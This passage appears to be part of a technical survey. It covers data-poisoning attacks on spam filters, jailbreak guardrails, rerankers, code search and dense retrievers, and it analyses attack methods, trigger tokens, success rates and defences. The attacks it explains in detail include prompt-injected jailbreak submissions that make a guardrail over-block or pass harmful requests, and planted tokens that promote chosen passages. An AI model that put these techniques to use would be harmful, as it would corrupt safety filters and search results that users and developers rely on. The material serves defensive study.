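Email filters had this problem much earlier. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) recounts a 2004 experiment that added common English words to spam. In one test, the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67%, and in another from 94% to 84%. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that learns a spam score for each word. Their attacker sent emails full of ordinary words, which entered the training set as spam.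 When these emails made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure understates how much text the attack used, because the emails were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the rest together.

A narrower version of the attack targeted a single email that the attacker expected the victim to receive, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who could guess 30% of the words in each target email changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets, but this took 300 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000.

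Nelson and colleagues studied over-blocking with an attacker limited to examples from the harmful class, so all of their attack emails were labeled "spam". Huang and colleagues call this limit unexplored, but they are wrong about over-blocking. Nelson and colleagues did not try to get spam delivered with emails labeled "spam", and they expected that to require emails with the opposite label.

### Shortcut learning

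The over-blocking attack relies on shortcut learning, in which a model uses a feature that happens to accompany a label in the training data instead of the property the label describes. Suppose the expanding model has been tricked into writing multiple-choice exam questions that are harmless but labeled "unsafe". Since the questions contain no harmful content, the classifier can't use such content to predict the label, but the multiple-choice layout predicts it very well.

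The toy model's counting rule applies here with the labels reversed. For harmless text with some feature, the predicted probability of "unsafe" is the share of poisoned examples among the harmless training texts with that feature. With 60 poisoned examples and a threshold of 0.5, the classifier blocks such text if fewer than 60 of the 3,000 safe queries have the feature. If only five of those queries are multiple-choice questions, the predicted probability for a harmless multiple-choice question is 60/65, or 92%. The jailbreaks in the file do little to prevent this, since they are unsafe with or without the multiple-choice layout.

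Huang and colleagues tested five formats by putting the same questions from MMLU, a standard exam benchmark, into each. They then repeated the test on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions not used in the poisoning. JSON, HTML and YAML are formats that software uses to structure data and web pages. All figures are for 1% poisoning.

| Format targeted | MMLU questions blocked in that format | GPQA questions blocked in that format | Highest share of MMLU questions blocked in another format |
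|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 90.51% | 85.27% | 1.98% |
| Multiple choice | 100% | 100% | 23.21% |
| JSON | 100% | 98.21% | 7.69% |
| HTML | 100% | 100% | 0.28% |
| YAML | 100% | 100% | 0.28% |

Without poisoning, the guardrail blocked about 0% of questions in every format. The GPQA column shows that the classifier had learned the format rather than particular questions. The multiple-choice attack was less precise than the others, and also caused the guardrail to block about a fifth of the questions in plain text.

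The most likely explanation for the plain-text result is that the classifier learned a narrower feature, something like "exam question in plain text", which is rare in WildChat. If the feature were plain text alone, the toy model would predict a probability of only 2%, because nearly all ordinary chat queries are plain text and almost 3,000 safe examples would outnumber the 60 poisoned ones. The test questions were all exam questions too, so the 90.51% does not mean that the guardrail would have blocked nine in ten ordinary messages.

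### Subjects, product names and everyday questions

A subject can also serve as the shortcut. The researchers poisoned the guardrail against five MMLU subjects, one at a time. It then blocked 98% of questions on professional law, 96% on econometrics, 75% on international law, 73% on machine learning and 47% on high-school biology. On average, it blocked 77.8% of questions in the targeted subjects and 4.7% in the others. The attacks were precise except for the one on econometrics, which caused many false positives in related subjects such as machine learning. Subjects overlap, and a classifier that learns to block regression problems will presumably block them in any subject.

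The paper gives two sets of results for product names. In the main text, a guardrail poisoned against ChatGPT blocked 98% of the harmless queries that mentioned it and 19% of those that mentioned Claude. The caption of the main chart gives 95% for ChatGPT and less than 12% for the other assistants. These figures may come from different training runs. With a smaller batch size, guardrails poisoned against Claude and Gemini blocked 97% to 98% of queries about the target, but also 30% to 56% of those about its rivals. The attack on the named product was very effective in every version, but its precision depended on how the developer trained the guardrail. Some spillover is understandable because people ask similar questions about every assistant.

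The results for everyday questions are harder to reconcile. According to the introduction, 1% poisoning caused the guardrail to block up to 88% of general queries. The chart caption for this experiment gives 39% to 50% at 5% poisoning, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% without an attack. More poisoning should not block fewer queries, so the two results either describe different tests or contain an error. The lower figures are easier to rely on because the chart names the four sets of queries it covers.

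Even 39% is well above what the toy model predicts. At 5% poisoning, the training data contains 300 ordinary queries labeled "unsafe" and 3,000 labeled "safe", so the toy model gives "unsafe" a probability of 9%. The toy model treats ordinary queries as one group with a single common feature, whereas a large model can learn a small shortcut for each common phrase, and the effects of these shortcuts may add up.

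A developer would probably notice if the guardrail began to refuse 39% of ordinary traffic. Resetting the threshold, as Peng and colleagues did, would reduce the refusals, but the guardrail would miss more jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues do not describe doing this in their training, so it is unknown how much it would help. The spam experiments are not encouraging. When Nelson and colleagues let the filter adjust its thresholds, it stopped putting legitimate mail in the spam folder, but it rated almost all spam "unsure", even with an attack of only 1%.

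An attack on one subject would barely change the overall refusal rate. If one query in 200 concerns law and the guardrail blocks 98% of those, that rate rises by about half a percentage point. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports a similar result for guardrail probes, where an attack on a single topic kept the overall false positive rate within a factor of 1.5 of normal in all 30 settings.

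### Harmful requests that pass

The second attack plants a backdoor that makes the guardrail pass harmful requests. The attacker keeps a certain concept out of the unsafe examples while it still appears in safe ones, so the model learns to treat the concept as a sign of safety. At 1% poisoning, up to 96% of general harmful requests passed when they contained the trigger. With a different concept, 87% of harmful requests passed, compared with 6% for an unpoisoned guardrail, and 55% of the jailbreaks from one strategy passed.

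Measurements suggest that the backdoor changes the model's internal representations as well as its final output. In the upper layers, adding the trigger to a harmful prompt moved the prompt's representation towards those of harmless prompts, but adding random text of the same length did not.

An earlier abstract of *Rapid Poison* claimed that both attacks flip nearly all the labels they target. The June 2026 version limits this claim to some cases, which better fits the results, since they include flip rates of 47% for biology and 55% for jailbreaks.

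### Screening the submissions and replacing the expanding model

Huang and colleagues tested two defences. In the first, a small Gemini model checked each submission for injected instructions before the expanding model read it. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The miss rate varied with the purpose of the attack and was 24.1% for submissions meant to get coding requests blocked and 18.5% for those aimed at multiple-choice questions.

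At the average rate, about two of the 18 poisoned submissions would get through and add perhaps six examples to the training set, or 0.1%. The researchers report no guardrail trained on the screened submissions, so we don't know whether so few examples could still do harm. An attacker could also send more, but getting 18 past the screen would take about 175 submissions, and a developer might well notice that many.

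Discarding a suspicious submission would be safer than repairing it. When the screening model tried to cut out the injected part, it deleted the whole text in 35% of the correctly detected cases and left remnants in 56%. Discarding a submission matters little when there are 300 examples of the same strategy, but more when it is the only known example of a new jailbreak.

The second defence replaced the expanding model with Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with extra training to resist prompt injection. It ignored the injected instructions, and false positives on professional law fell from 98% to 0%. This is the strongest defensive result in the paper, though it covers only one target. Consistent with this result, when the attackers used no injection and just worked a product name into their jailbreaks, the filter blocked only 6% to 9.5% of harmless queries about the product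 at 1% poisoning. Most of the damage therefore depends on whether the expanding model follows instructions in the text it is meant to copy.

The defence need not weaken the guardrail much, because Peng and colleagues got their main results with an ordinary Llama model of the same size. But Huang and colleagues do not report how many real jailbreaks the guardrail caught after training on SecAlign's variants, so it is unclear how much the defence weakens the guardrail.

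The researchers also warn against reading too much into either result. They used fixed injections written by hand, and others have since broken both SecAlign and several detectors with attacks that adapt to the defence. The researchers expect automated methods to find an injection that works on any expanding model. Their experiments did not test this, but a defence tested only on fixed attacks has not been tested against a serious attacker. SecAlign also protects only against poisoning through the expanding model. When the researchers put the backdoor examples straight into the training set, the guardrail still learned the backdoor.

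### Can a filter be fast, useful and hard to poison?

Huang and colleagues argue in the impact statement that rapid-response systems cannot adapt quickly to new threats, generalise well enough to remain useful, and resist manipulation of their training data all at the same time. They offer no proof. The SecAlign result counts against a strict reading of this claim, since a single change of model removed the false positives without slowing anything down, at least for a fixed attack.

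There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that generalisation and resistance conflict. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, consider a task for which the best learning method needs *n* clean examples to classify an input correctly. They conjecture that with a training set of *N* examples, no defence can tolerate more poisoned examples than roughly

$$\frac{N}{n}$$

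up to a constant factor. If *N* is 6,000 and *n* is 600, the limit is in the order of 10. If *n* is 50, it is in the order of 120. A method that generalises well from few examples can therefore be made harder to poison, which is the reverse of the supposed trade-off.

The proposed way to get this resistance is to have several models vote. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and follows the majority. A poisoned example can corrupt only the model whose part contains it. If models can learn well from less data, the developer can divide the data into more parts, which makes the majority harder to corrupt. In tests on small photographs and traffic signs, Wang and colleagues doubled and tripled the number of poisoned examples that such a vote could provably withstand by making the individual models learn more from less data.

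The conjecture has been proved only for a few simplified tasks, and it concerns attacks on one chosen input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the conjecture may exaggerate the danger of attacks on all inputs at once, because the same poisoned examples may not work against every input. The guardrail results are consistent with this. The guardrail blocked 98% of law questions at 1% poisoning but, by the more reliable figure, at most half of general queries at 5%.

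Applying the vote to Rapid Response reveals a real conflict, but a narrower one than Huang and colleagues describe. To withstand 18 poisoned submissions, a developer would need at least 37 models that agree when there is no attack, so that 19 remain if the attacker corrupts 18. All the variants of one submission would have to go to the same model, which would leave each model with about 24 of the 900 originals. Running 37 guardrails on every prompt would also take a lot of compute. If somebody reports a truly new jailbreak, only one model is trained on it, and the other 36 may outvote it. The protection against a single malicious submission therefore also keeps the system from acting on a single honest one, although Rapid Response is meant to act on the first report.

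The developer can avoid this conflict if it has another way to tell the two apart. The over-blocking attack fills the unsafe half of the training set with harmless text, and a question about contract law is visibly not a jailbreak, so a second model could check every generated variant for harmful content before training. Huang and colleagues mention such a filter without testing it, and they worry that it would also remove unusual but genuine variants. Encoded jailbreaks would be an obvious problem, because they look like nonsense until decoded. Checking 3,000 short texts would probably add little delay, since Anthropic already needs one to two hours to evaluate a new classifier and sometimes days to deploy it.

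## A reranker that puts the marked passage first

A reranker compares texts with one another, whereas a guardrail classifier compares one text with a fixed threshold. To put a passage first, an attacker therefore has to make it beat every other candidate for every query. In the same study as their guardrail experiment, Tong and colleagues tested whether poisoned training data could do this. They trained BERT-base-uncased, the smaller of Google's two original BERT models, as a reranker on 200,000 passages from MS MARCO, a public dataset of real search queries with passages that human annotators labeled as relevant. They inserted the token "cf" into 20,000 of the passages, or 10%. On 6,980 test queries, the trained model ranked the passage with the token first 96.9% of the time.

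### How a token comes to mean relevance

*Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (Nogueira and Cho, 2019) introduced the standard way to turn BERT into a reranker. The model is a cross-encoder in which a small output layer turns BERT's summary of the query and passage into a probability that the passage is relevant. Each training example was a query and a passage, labelled "relevant" or "non-relevant". The non-relevant passages came from the top 1,000 results of BM25, an older search method based on matching words, so the model had to learn more than word overlap.

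The toy guardrail needs only a small change to describe such a model. Let the score of passage *c* for query *q* be

$$s(q,c) = m(q,c) + v\,t(c), \qquad P(\text{relevant}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(q,c)}}$$

where *m* measures how well the passage answers the query, *t* is 1 if the passage contains the token and 0 if not, and *v* is the token's learned weight. Suppose that every training passage with the token has the label "relevant". One training step on such an example, with learning rate *η*, changes the weight by

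$$\Delta v = \eta\,\big(1-P(\text{relevant})\big)$$

This is always positive, whatever the query. The query affects only the size of the step, through *P*.

A cross-encoder could also learn a narrower rule, such as that the token signals relevance when the query mentions heaters. If the model had a separate weight for that combination, only marked passages paired with a heater query would change it. If 20 of the 20,000 marked examples have such a query, the general weight *v* gets a thousand times as many upward steps as the heater weight. The model therefore learns to treat the token as a sign of relevance to any query, because the queries in the training data are varied.

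To show the effect on a ranking, this example uses the earlier query about leaving a fan heater on overnight, four candidate passages with invented scores, and a token weight of 6.

| Passage | Score without the token | Token added to the seller's page | Token added to the hose review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire service's warning | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Heater manual | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Seller's page recommending all-night use | 0.5 | **6.5** | 0.5 |
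| Review of garden hoses | −4.0 | −4.0 | **2.0** |

With the token, the seller's page moves from third place to first. The hose review gains just as much but only reaches second, because it started 7 points behind the fire service. A marked passage *c*\* comes first only if

$$v > \max_{c\neq c^*} m(q,c) - m(q,c^*)$$

The other passages keep their scores and their relative order. If two attackers each added the token to a page, neither page would gain an advantage over the other, and the one that answered the query better would rank higher.

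To win 96.9% of the time, the token has to be a stronger sign of relevance than a good answer is. If the model only learned to treat marked passages like other relevant passages, they would tie with the best honest candidate. A stronger signal is plausible in MS MARCO, where, according to Nogueira and Cho, a query has on average one passage labelled relevant among its 1,000 candidates. Several of the others may answer the query nearly as well, so a model can't be very sure which one the annotators chose. If every marked passage is labelled "relevant", the model can be almost certain of the label when it sees the token, and its score for a marked passage can keep rising after its scores for honest passages have levelled off.

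### Two measures that follow different passages

The paper gives four figures for each model. The query counts in brackets follow from the percentages.

| Model | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Hit@10 | MRR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 96.9% (about 6,760) | 98.0% (about 6,840) | 98.5% (about 6,875) | 0.205 |
| Clean | 0.687% (about 48) | 3.13% (about 220) | 6.81% (about 475) | 0.226 |

The three Hit@k columns clearly refer to the marked passage. The clean model, which was not trained to favour the token, ranked that passage first for about 48 queries, and the poisoned model did so for about 6,760. Poisoning therefore accounts for almost all of the attack's success, unlike in the guardrail experiment, where the clean model already gave the attacker's answer 45% of the time.

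The poisoned model failed to rank the marked passage first in 3.1% of cases, and in about half of those it left the passage out of the top ten. The token probably had little effect on some of these inputs, because if it always added the same amount to a passage's score, we would expect most of these passages to rank second or third.

The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) in the last column cannot describe the same passage as the hit rates. A passage in first place contributes 1 to the MRR, so a Hit@1 of 96.9% means the MRR must be at least 0.969. The other two hit rates narrow the range to between 0.972 and 0.975, but the paper reports 0.205. In the clean row, the MRR is too high instead. A passage that reaches the top ten contributes at most 1 to MRR@10 and any other passage contributes nothing, so MRR@10 cannot exceed Hit@10, but the reported MRR@10 of 0.226 is more than three times the Hit@10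 of 0.0681.

The most likely explanation is that the MRR column is based on the rank of the passage that answers the query. Tong and colleagues do not define the column, so this is an inference, but it fits how researchers normally use MS MARCO. *Investigating the Successes and Failures of BERT for Passage Re-Ranking* (2019) notes that most queries in the dataset have one relevant document and that the dataset's creators suggest MRR@10 as the metric. On this reading, the hit rates measure the attack and the MRR measures ordinary search quality.

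It also seems that the lists in the MRR test did not contain a marked passage. When a marked passage takes first place, a relevant passage at rank *r* drops to *r* + 1, and its contribution falls from 1/*r* to 1/(*r* + 1). With *x* for the old contribution, the new one is *x*/(1 + *x*), a curve that flattens as *x* grows. The average of the new contributions therefore can't be higher than the curve's value at the old average:

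$$\frac{0.226}{1+0.226} \approx 0.184$$

Leaving 3.1% of the lists undisturbed raises this ceiling to at most 0.193, which is still below the reported 0.205. Unless the poisoned model was better than the clean one at ordinary ranking, Tong and colleagues must have measured MRR on lists without the token. Their MRR would then be the counterpart of clean accuracy.

The poisoned reranker's MRR was 0.205, which is 0.021 (about 9%) lower than the clean model's, whereas the guardrail's clean accuracy did not fall. The drop is about three times the largest standard error that sampling 6,980 queries could produce, so the two rerankers probably do differ in quality. Poisoning may not explain the whole drop, because two training runs on identical data also produce slightly different models, and the paper reports only one figure for each model. A developer who had not also trained a clean model would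 have nothing to compare the 0.205 with.

That number would have looked poor in 2025 even without a comparison. Six years earlier, Nogueira and Cho had reached 0.347 with the same size of BERT, while BM25 alone scored 0.167. The clean model's 0.226 is close to the 0.218 they list for KNRM, a neural ranking model from before BERT. The later rerankers that *HYRR* (2022) compares on the same development set score between 0.368 and 0.424.

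Part of the gap may come from the amount of training. Nogueira and Cho used 12.8 million query-passage pairs, but their larger BERT still scored about 0.29 when trained on only 100,000, so a small training set doesn't fully explain the score of 0.226. The candidate lists may also have differed. If a list leaves out the relevant passage, every reranker scores zero on that query.

A weak reranker may be easier to manipulate because the token has a smaller gap to close between its scores for good and bad passages. The toy model only partly supports this. If the marked passages are irrelevant but labelled relevant, a better reranker initially gives them lower scores, so its error on each is larger and training raises the token's weight, *v*, further. A better reranker then has both a wider gap and a larger token weight. Only an experiment on a strong reranker could show which effect is larger.

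### Labels, lists and access

The case study takes up three sentences and a small table. Tong and colleagues add no details of the set-up on their conference poster, where they loosely describe the attack as poisoning the "RAG training corpus" to fool "the retriever". The experiment changed the training data of the second-stage model, and involved neither corpus poisoning nor a retriever in the usual sense.

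The most important omission concerns the labels. Tong and colleagues do not say whether they put the token into passages that were already relevant or into irrelevant ones whose labels they changed to "relevant". In the toy model the difference is large. Let the reranker give relevant passages a score of +3 and irrelevant ones −3 before the token has any weight. A marked passage with a false label then pushes *v* upward with a force of 0.953, and a marked passage with an honest label with a force of 0.047. The ratio is

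$$\frac{1-P(-3)}{1-P(+3)} = e^{3} \approx 20$$

When a passage is correctly labeled as relevant, its content already predicts the label and leaves little error for the token to correct, whereas only the token can predict a false label.

The same paper's experiments on judges show how much the attacker's access can matter. Tong and colleagues tested three levels of access, each with the same rare token and a 10% poisoning rate. An attacker who could only add the token to responses that already had the top score got the top score for 1.25% of new responses. An attacker who could also set the labels, but only on a random part of the data, got it for 25%. With full access, the attacker could also choose the examples, so that every poisoned label was a changed one, and got the top score for 93.8%.

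Tong and colleagues describe reranking as a more general form of pairwise judging, in which a model picks the better of two responses. For pairwise judges, the attack worked well only with full access, which raised the share of wins from 22.5% to 95%. The lowest level of access raised it from 18.8% to 31.2%, and the middle level slightly lowered it. The reranker's 96.9% therefore looks like a result of full access, but the comparison doesn't prove it. A standard BERT reranker scores each passage separately, so it is more like a judge that scores individual responses than a pairwise one. The reranker was also trained on 20,000 marked examples, compared with about 10,000 for the judges.

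So the 96.9% may apply to an attacker who can rewrite any label in the training file. An attacker who only publishes good web pages containing an odd token, and hopes a developer will collect them, might achieve far less.

The candidate lists are also missing from the paper, but the clean model's hit rates allow a guess at their length. If the marked passage sat at a random place in a list of *N* candidates, it would be among the first *k* in a share *k*/*N* of the lists. The three hit rates then imply

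$$\frac{1}{0.00687}\approx 146, \qquad \frac{5}{0.0313}\approx 160, \qquad \frac{10}{0.0681}\approx 147$$

These hit rates are consistent, within sampling error, with a list of about 150 passages. If the list was that long, the marked passages would have been arbitrary, with no special relevance to the query, and the poisoned model would have moved them past about 149 others. In the toy list, this corresponds to lifting the hose review to first place as well as the seller's page. Longer lists could produce the same hit rates if the marked passages were somewhat better than average, so the estimate of 150 is only the simplest interpretation.

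The paper also does not say where in the passage the token appeared. Its appendix lists training settings only for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the reranker's learning rate and number of passes over the training data are missing. Another group could reproduce the general idea from the paper but not this particular result.

### Words that move a clean reranker

An unpoisoned reranker may also respond to odd words, which would let an attacker change rankings without touching the training data. To test this, Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022), in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, fine-tuned the same BERT model on clean MS MARCO passages and used its gradients to search for words that would raise or lower a passage's score when added at its start. Three words, chosen separately for each query and passage, were enough on average to lift a passage from below 50th place into the top three of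 a list of 100.

Many of the words that raised a document's rank came from the query itself. In a second dataset of longer web documents, about half of them did. But others recurred across unrelated queries. "Tornadoes" and "hurricane" raised the rank of documents on many subjects, and "acceptable" lowered it. The researchers also looked for one set of words that would work for all queries. That set had a strong effect, though a smaller one than words chosen for each query.

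In the toy model, these words have a weight *v* that is nonzero by accident. Wang, Lyu and Anand could not say where the weights came from, but they found that the rank-raising words were uncommon in the documents and barely helped predict the relevance labels. This is what one would expect, because clean training barely changes the weights that rare words have after BERT's original training on general text.

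Poisoning lets an attacker choose in advance which token will raise a passage's rank, use that token for every query, and write passages without needing the model's gradients. In Tong and colleagues' test, "cf" had no such effect on the clean reranker. A fair account of what poisoning adds should still consider accidental weaknesses, since an attacker with a copy of the reranker could reach the top three for a given query without poisoning any data.

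### One small model and one visible token

BERT dates from 2018, and the version in this experiment has about 110 million parameters. Current rerankers can be far larger. *VerTox* (2026), for instance, tests crafted documents on ranking models that range from compact encoders to language models with billions of parameters. The explanation above applies at any size, since any model that reads the query and the passage together can learn to give weight to one token. There is some indirect evidence from the judges. With full access and 10% poisoning, three different models with 7 or 8 billion parameters learned the same rare token, and their rate of top scores rose to between 79% and 94%. But writing feedback and a grade is a different task from reranking, so we can't infer a success rate for a modern reranker from these results.

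The poisoning rate was high and the trigger was easy to see. Poisoning 10% of the 12.8 million pairs that Nogueira and Cho used would take 1.28 million marked pairs. Tong and colleagues tried lower rates on their judges, where 1% was often enough, but not on the reranker. A developer who counted unusual words in the training passages would find the trigger, "cf", in a tenth of them.

BERT-base-uncased ignores case, so it also reads "CF", a common abbreviation for cystic fibrosis, as the trigger "cf". A poisoned reranker might therefore promote legitimate medical pages that use the abbreviation, and a developer who noticed them at the top of unrelated searches would have a clue to the poisoning. Such pages in the clean data would hardly weaken the backdoor. Even if 200 of the 180,000 unmarked passages contained the abbreviation and were labeled "non-relevant", the 20,000 marked ones would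 outnumber them a hundred to one.

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a test of poisoned training on a current reranker. *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey by Tran, Dang and colleagues (August 2026), considers three parts of a RAG system that an attacker might target: the document collection, the retriever and the language model. The survey treats reranking only as a defence, a stage at which the system can demote suspicious passages. Recent experiments that include a reranker do not poison it either. Nie and colleagues rule out any change to its weights, and *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) measures how manipulated documents fare against unpoisoned rerankers.

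These studies test how well a reranker without a backdoor copes with bad documents. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reports that reranking can strongly reduce the effect of earlier attacks with planted documents, but the paper also proposes a stronger attack. A developer who adds a reranker for this protection relies on its training data being clean. If the reranker had a backdoor like the one in Tong and colleagues' experiment, it would move a planted document to the top.

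Ranking the marked passage first also does not necessarily produce a wrong answer. In a real system, the retriever must first select the passage as a candidate. The language model then receives it alongside other passages and may base its answer on those instead, or may not use the passage because it is off topic, such as one about garden hoses when the question is about heaters. Tong and colleagues tested the ranking but did not connect a language model to it.

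The closest recent experiment that did measure answers tested retrievers with a trigger in the user's question. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) poisoned 9.1% of the training examples. The trigger lowered the final answers' F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answers, by 18.8 to 30.9 points. Because the attack made the retriever return passages of little relevance, the drop reflects how a language model answers when given poor evidence. The experiment did not measure how often a marked passage in first place would lead the model to repeat a particular falsehood.

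## Poisoned training data in code search and dense retrieval

In Tong and colleagues' reranker, one token raised a passage's rank for any query. Other researchers have planted backdoors that also depend on the query, both in code search, which finds program code that matches a description, and in dense retrieval, the embedding-based first stage of a search system. In these attacks, a marked document rises only when the person searching unknowingly supplies part of the trigger in the query.

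### A keyword in the query and a mark in the code

Neural code search models usually embed the query and the code separately, as a retriever does, and learn from functions paired with their descriptions. Much of their training data comes from public GitHub repositories. *You See What I Want You to See* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore considers an attacker who publishes code there and waits for a developer to collect it.

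In one attack on code search, researchers picked a common keyword, "file", and found functions whose descriptions contain it. They gave these functions a few extra lines of code, which have no effect when the program runs. The descriptions still fit the functions, so this is clean-label poisoning. Once a model has trained on the data, an attacker can add the same lines to a faulty function to make it rank higher in searches containing "file".

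The training set contained about 412,000 Python functions. In the main experiment, the researchers marked all those with "file" in the description, about 25,500 or 6.2%. To measure the effect, they added the lines to the function halfway down the results for each test query and recorded its new position as a percentage of the list, with 0% at the top. They tested a recurrent network (an older design that reads text word by word), a small Transformer trained from scratch, and CodeBERT, a Transformer pretrained on a large amount of code.

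| Model | MRR before poisoning | Position for "file" queries, before and after | Share reaching the top five | Position for other queries, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.191 | 50.4% → 4.4% | 73.0% | 47.9% → 82.7% |
| Transformer | 0.578 | 48.9% → 7.9% | 5.2% | 46.7% → 67.5% |
| CodeBERT | 0.929 | 43.8% → 29.1% | 0% | 45.4% → 53.0% |

Ordinary search quality fell only slightly, except in the recurrent network, where MRR dropped to 0.164.

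The last column shows how this backdoor differs from the reranker's. In searches without the keyword, the mark made a function's position worse. The toy model needs two weights to describe this:

$$s(q,c) = m(q,c) + \big(v\,k(q) - u\big)\,t(c)$$

Here *k* is 1 if the query contains the keyword, and *t* is 1 if the code contains the mark. Training moves each query closer to its own code and further from other code. Marked code is the correct match only for "file" queries, so it appears only as a wrong match for every other query, which makes *u* positive. The mark therefore adds *v* − *u* to the score for "file" queries and subtracts *u* from the score for other queries.

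The previous section left open whether a better ranking model is harder to poison. In this experiment, the attack changed the rankings of the best model, CodeBERT, the least, and Wan and colleagues credit its pretraining. But CodeBERT made only 4 passes over the poisoned data, while the other two models made 40, so its backdoor had less time to form. The result also depended on the keyword: with "data" instead of "file", the same attack moved marked code to 13.8% in CodeBERT's rankings, although almost none of it reached the top five.

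The attack also did much better when the attacker marked every "file" function. The recurrent network then put 73.0% of the test functions in the top five, compared with 0.3%, 3.0% and 11.1% when a quarter, a half and three quarters were marked. One explanation is that as long as some correct answers have no mark, the model still has to recognise a good answer without it. That wouldn't explain the jump if the attacker added marked copies to the original data, as the paper describes in one place, because unmarked answers would remain even at the highest rate. Somebody who publishes code on GitHub can't mark everyone else's, so 73% is probably out of reach in practice. The average position depended less on the rate, and was 14.0% even with a quarter of the functions marked (1.6% of the training data).

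### A mark that programmers overlook

Lines of code that do nothing look odd to a programmer. In *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (2023), Sun, Chen and colleagues instead added a short marker to the name of a function or variable. They attacked CodeBERT and a similar pretrained model, CodeT5, with three keywords and poisoning rates of 5% to 12%. On average, the attack moved marked code from 47.4% to 11.1% of the way down the list, while the older attack moved it to 27.7% on the same models. MRR fell from 0.928 to 0.923.

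Only 1.6% of marked functions that started in the middle of the list reached the top five. When Sun and colleagues marked the function in eleventh place instead, 78.8% reached the top ten and 40.1% reached the top five. The toy model predicts this difference, because a function in eleventh place has a smaller gap to close. The backdoor is therefore most useful for promoting code that almost answers the query, such as a working function with a security flaw.

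Arbitrary tokens worked poorly as marks in CodeBERT. Four such tokens left the code at an average rank of 44.9%, compared with 21.3% for tokens that ordinary code for the same keyword already tended to contain. The arbitrary token "cf" did work in the reranker, possibly because the reranker could treat it as a sign of relevance to any query, whereas CodeBERT had to learn to link a token to one keyword in four passes over the data.

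These results also vary a good deal between studies. When Sun and colleagues repeated the older attack on CodeBERT with the keyword "data", the marked code ranked 27.7% from the top, twice as far down as the 13.8% that Wan and colleagues had reported. Differences of ten points between two models or two keywords may therefore mean little.

Sun and colleagues tested whether people would notice the marks by asking six computer science students to label 100 functions per attack, 25 of which were poisoned. By majority vote, the three students who had seen examples of backdoors in ordinary text found all the functions marked with useless lines, but only 40% of those marked with altered names. In the second case, 48% of the functions they flagged were poisoned. Random flagging would give 25%, so the students did notice something, but the group was too small to show how professional programmers would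 do.

Two standard detectors did worse than the students. Both look for groups or outliers in the trained model's internal representations of the examples. In 15 of 16 tests on the altered names, the detectors flagged a smaller share of the poisoned functions than of the clean ones, so picking functions at random would have worked at least as well. Against the older attack, Wan and colleagues detected at most 26.7% of the poisoned functions.

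*Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces KillBadCode, a better detector for these attacks that does not use the poisoned model. KillBadCode trains a simple language model, which predicts each token from the three before it, on a small amount of clean code. It then deletes the tokens of each function one at a time, checks whether the rest becomes more predictable, and adds up the improvement for each token over the whole dataset. An odd name that appears in thousands of functions therefore gets a much larger total than one that appears in a single function.

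KillBadCode was run in 20 tests with 1% of the examples poisoned, including tests with altered names in code search. It found every poisoned example and wrongly flagged 8.3% of the clean ones. From a file of 10,000 examples, a developer would discard the 100 poisoned ones and about 820 good ones, which is a tolerable loss if code is plentiful. Larger language models did worse. In one test, CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, flagged 93% of the clean examples. The researchers think this is because large models use the whole function as context, so one odd token changes their predictions less.

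The detector relies on the attacker inserting something unusual. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) examines backdoors whose trigger is a way of rewriting code without changing what it does. Such a trigger may leave no single odd token for the detector to find.

### Grammatical errors as a trigger

*Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on ordinary text search that uses grammatical errors in both the query and the passage as the trigger. The attack has two stages, and the attacker needs a different kind of access for each.

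In the first stage, data poisoning, the attacker adds grammatical errors to both the question and the answering passage in 20% of the training pairs. The errors imitate those in essays by learners of English, such as a wrong article or verb form. Each passage still answers its question, so the poisoning is clean-label. In the second stage, corpus poisoning, the attacker puts similar errors into the passages to be promoted and adds them to the searched collection. In the main experiment, these were 10,000 randomly chosen passages, or 0.048% of a collection of 21 million from Wikipedia. When a user makes a grammatical mistake in a query, the retriever tends to return passages with mistakes.

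The retriever was DPR, a standard design from 2020. On questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, at least one of the attacker's passages appeared in the top five results for 52.22% of queries with errors and 1.46% of queries without them. The poisoning did not reduce accuracy on queries without errors. The poisoned retriever found a right passage in its top five for 34.1% of them, compared with 33.5% for an unpoisoned retriever.

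The 52% success rate on SQuAD was the highest of five results. The others were 41.9%, 18.9%, 12.5% and 8.8%. An attack counted as successful if any of the 10,000 passages appeared, so 52% is not the chance of promoting one particular page. The main results also don't include a test of a clean retriever on queries with errors, and such a retriever might return badly written passages anyway. The researchers did run this comparison on a second retriever, Contriever. Its top-five rate rose from 1.6% without poisoning to 8.9% with it, so poisoning caused most of the effect, but the effect was much smaller than in DPR.

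The 0.048% figure describes only the second stage, and the first stage required errors in a fifth of the training data.

### Contrastive training and hard negatives

The success of the attack depended heavily on how the developer trained the retriever. A dense retriever learns by comparison. Each training example is a query *q* with a passage *p*⁺ that answers it, and the model has to score this passage above a set of wrong ones, the negatives $p_j$. The contrastive loss is

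$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,p^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,p^+)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s(q,p_j)/\tau}}$$

where *s* is the similarity score and the temperature *τ* controls how strongly differences in score count. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right passage.

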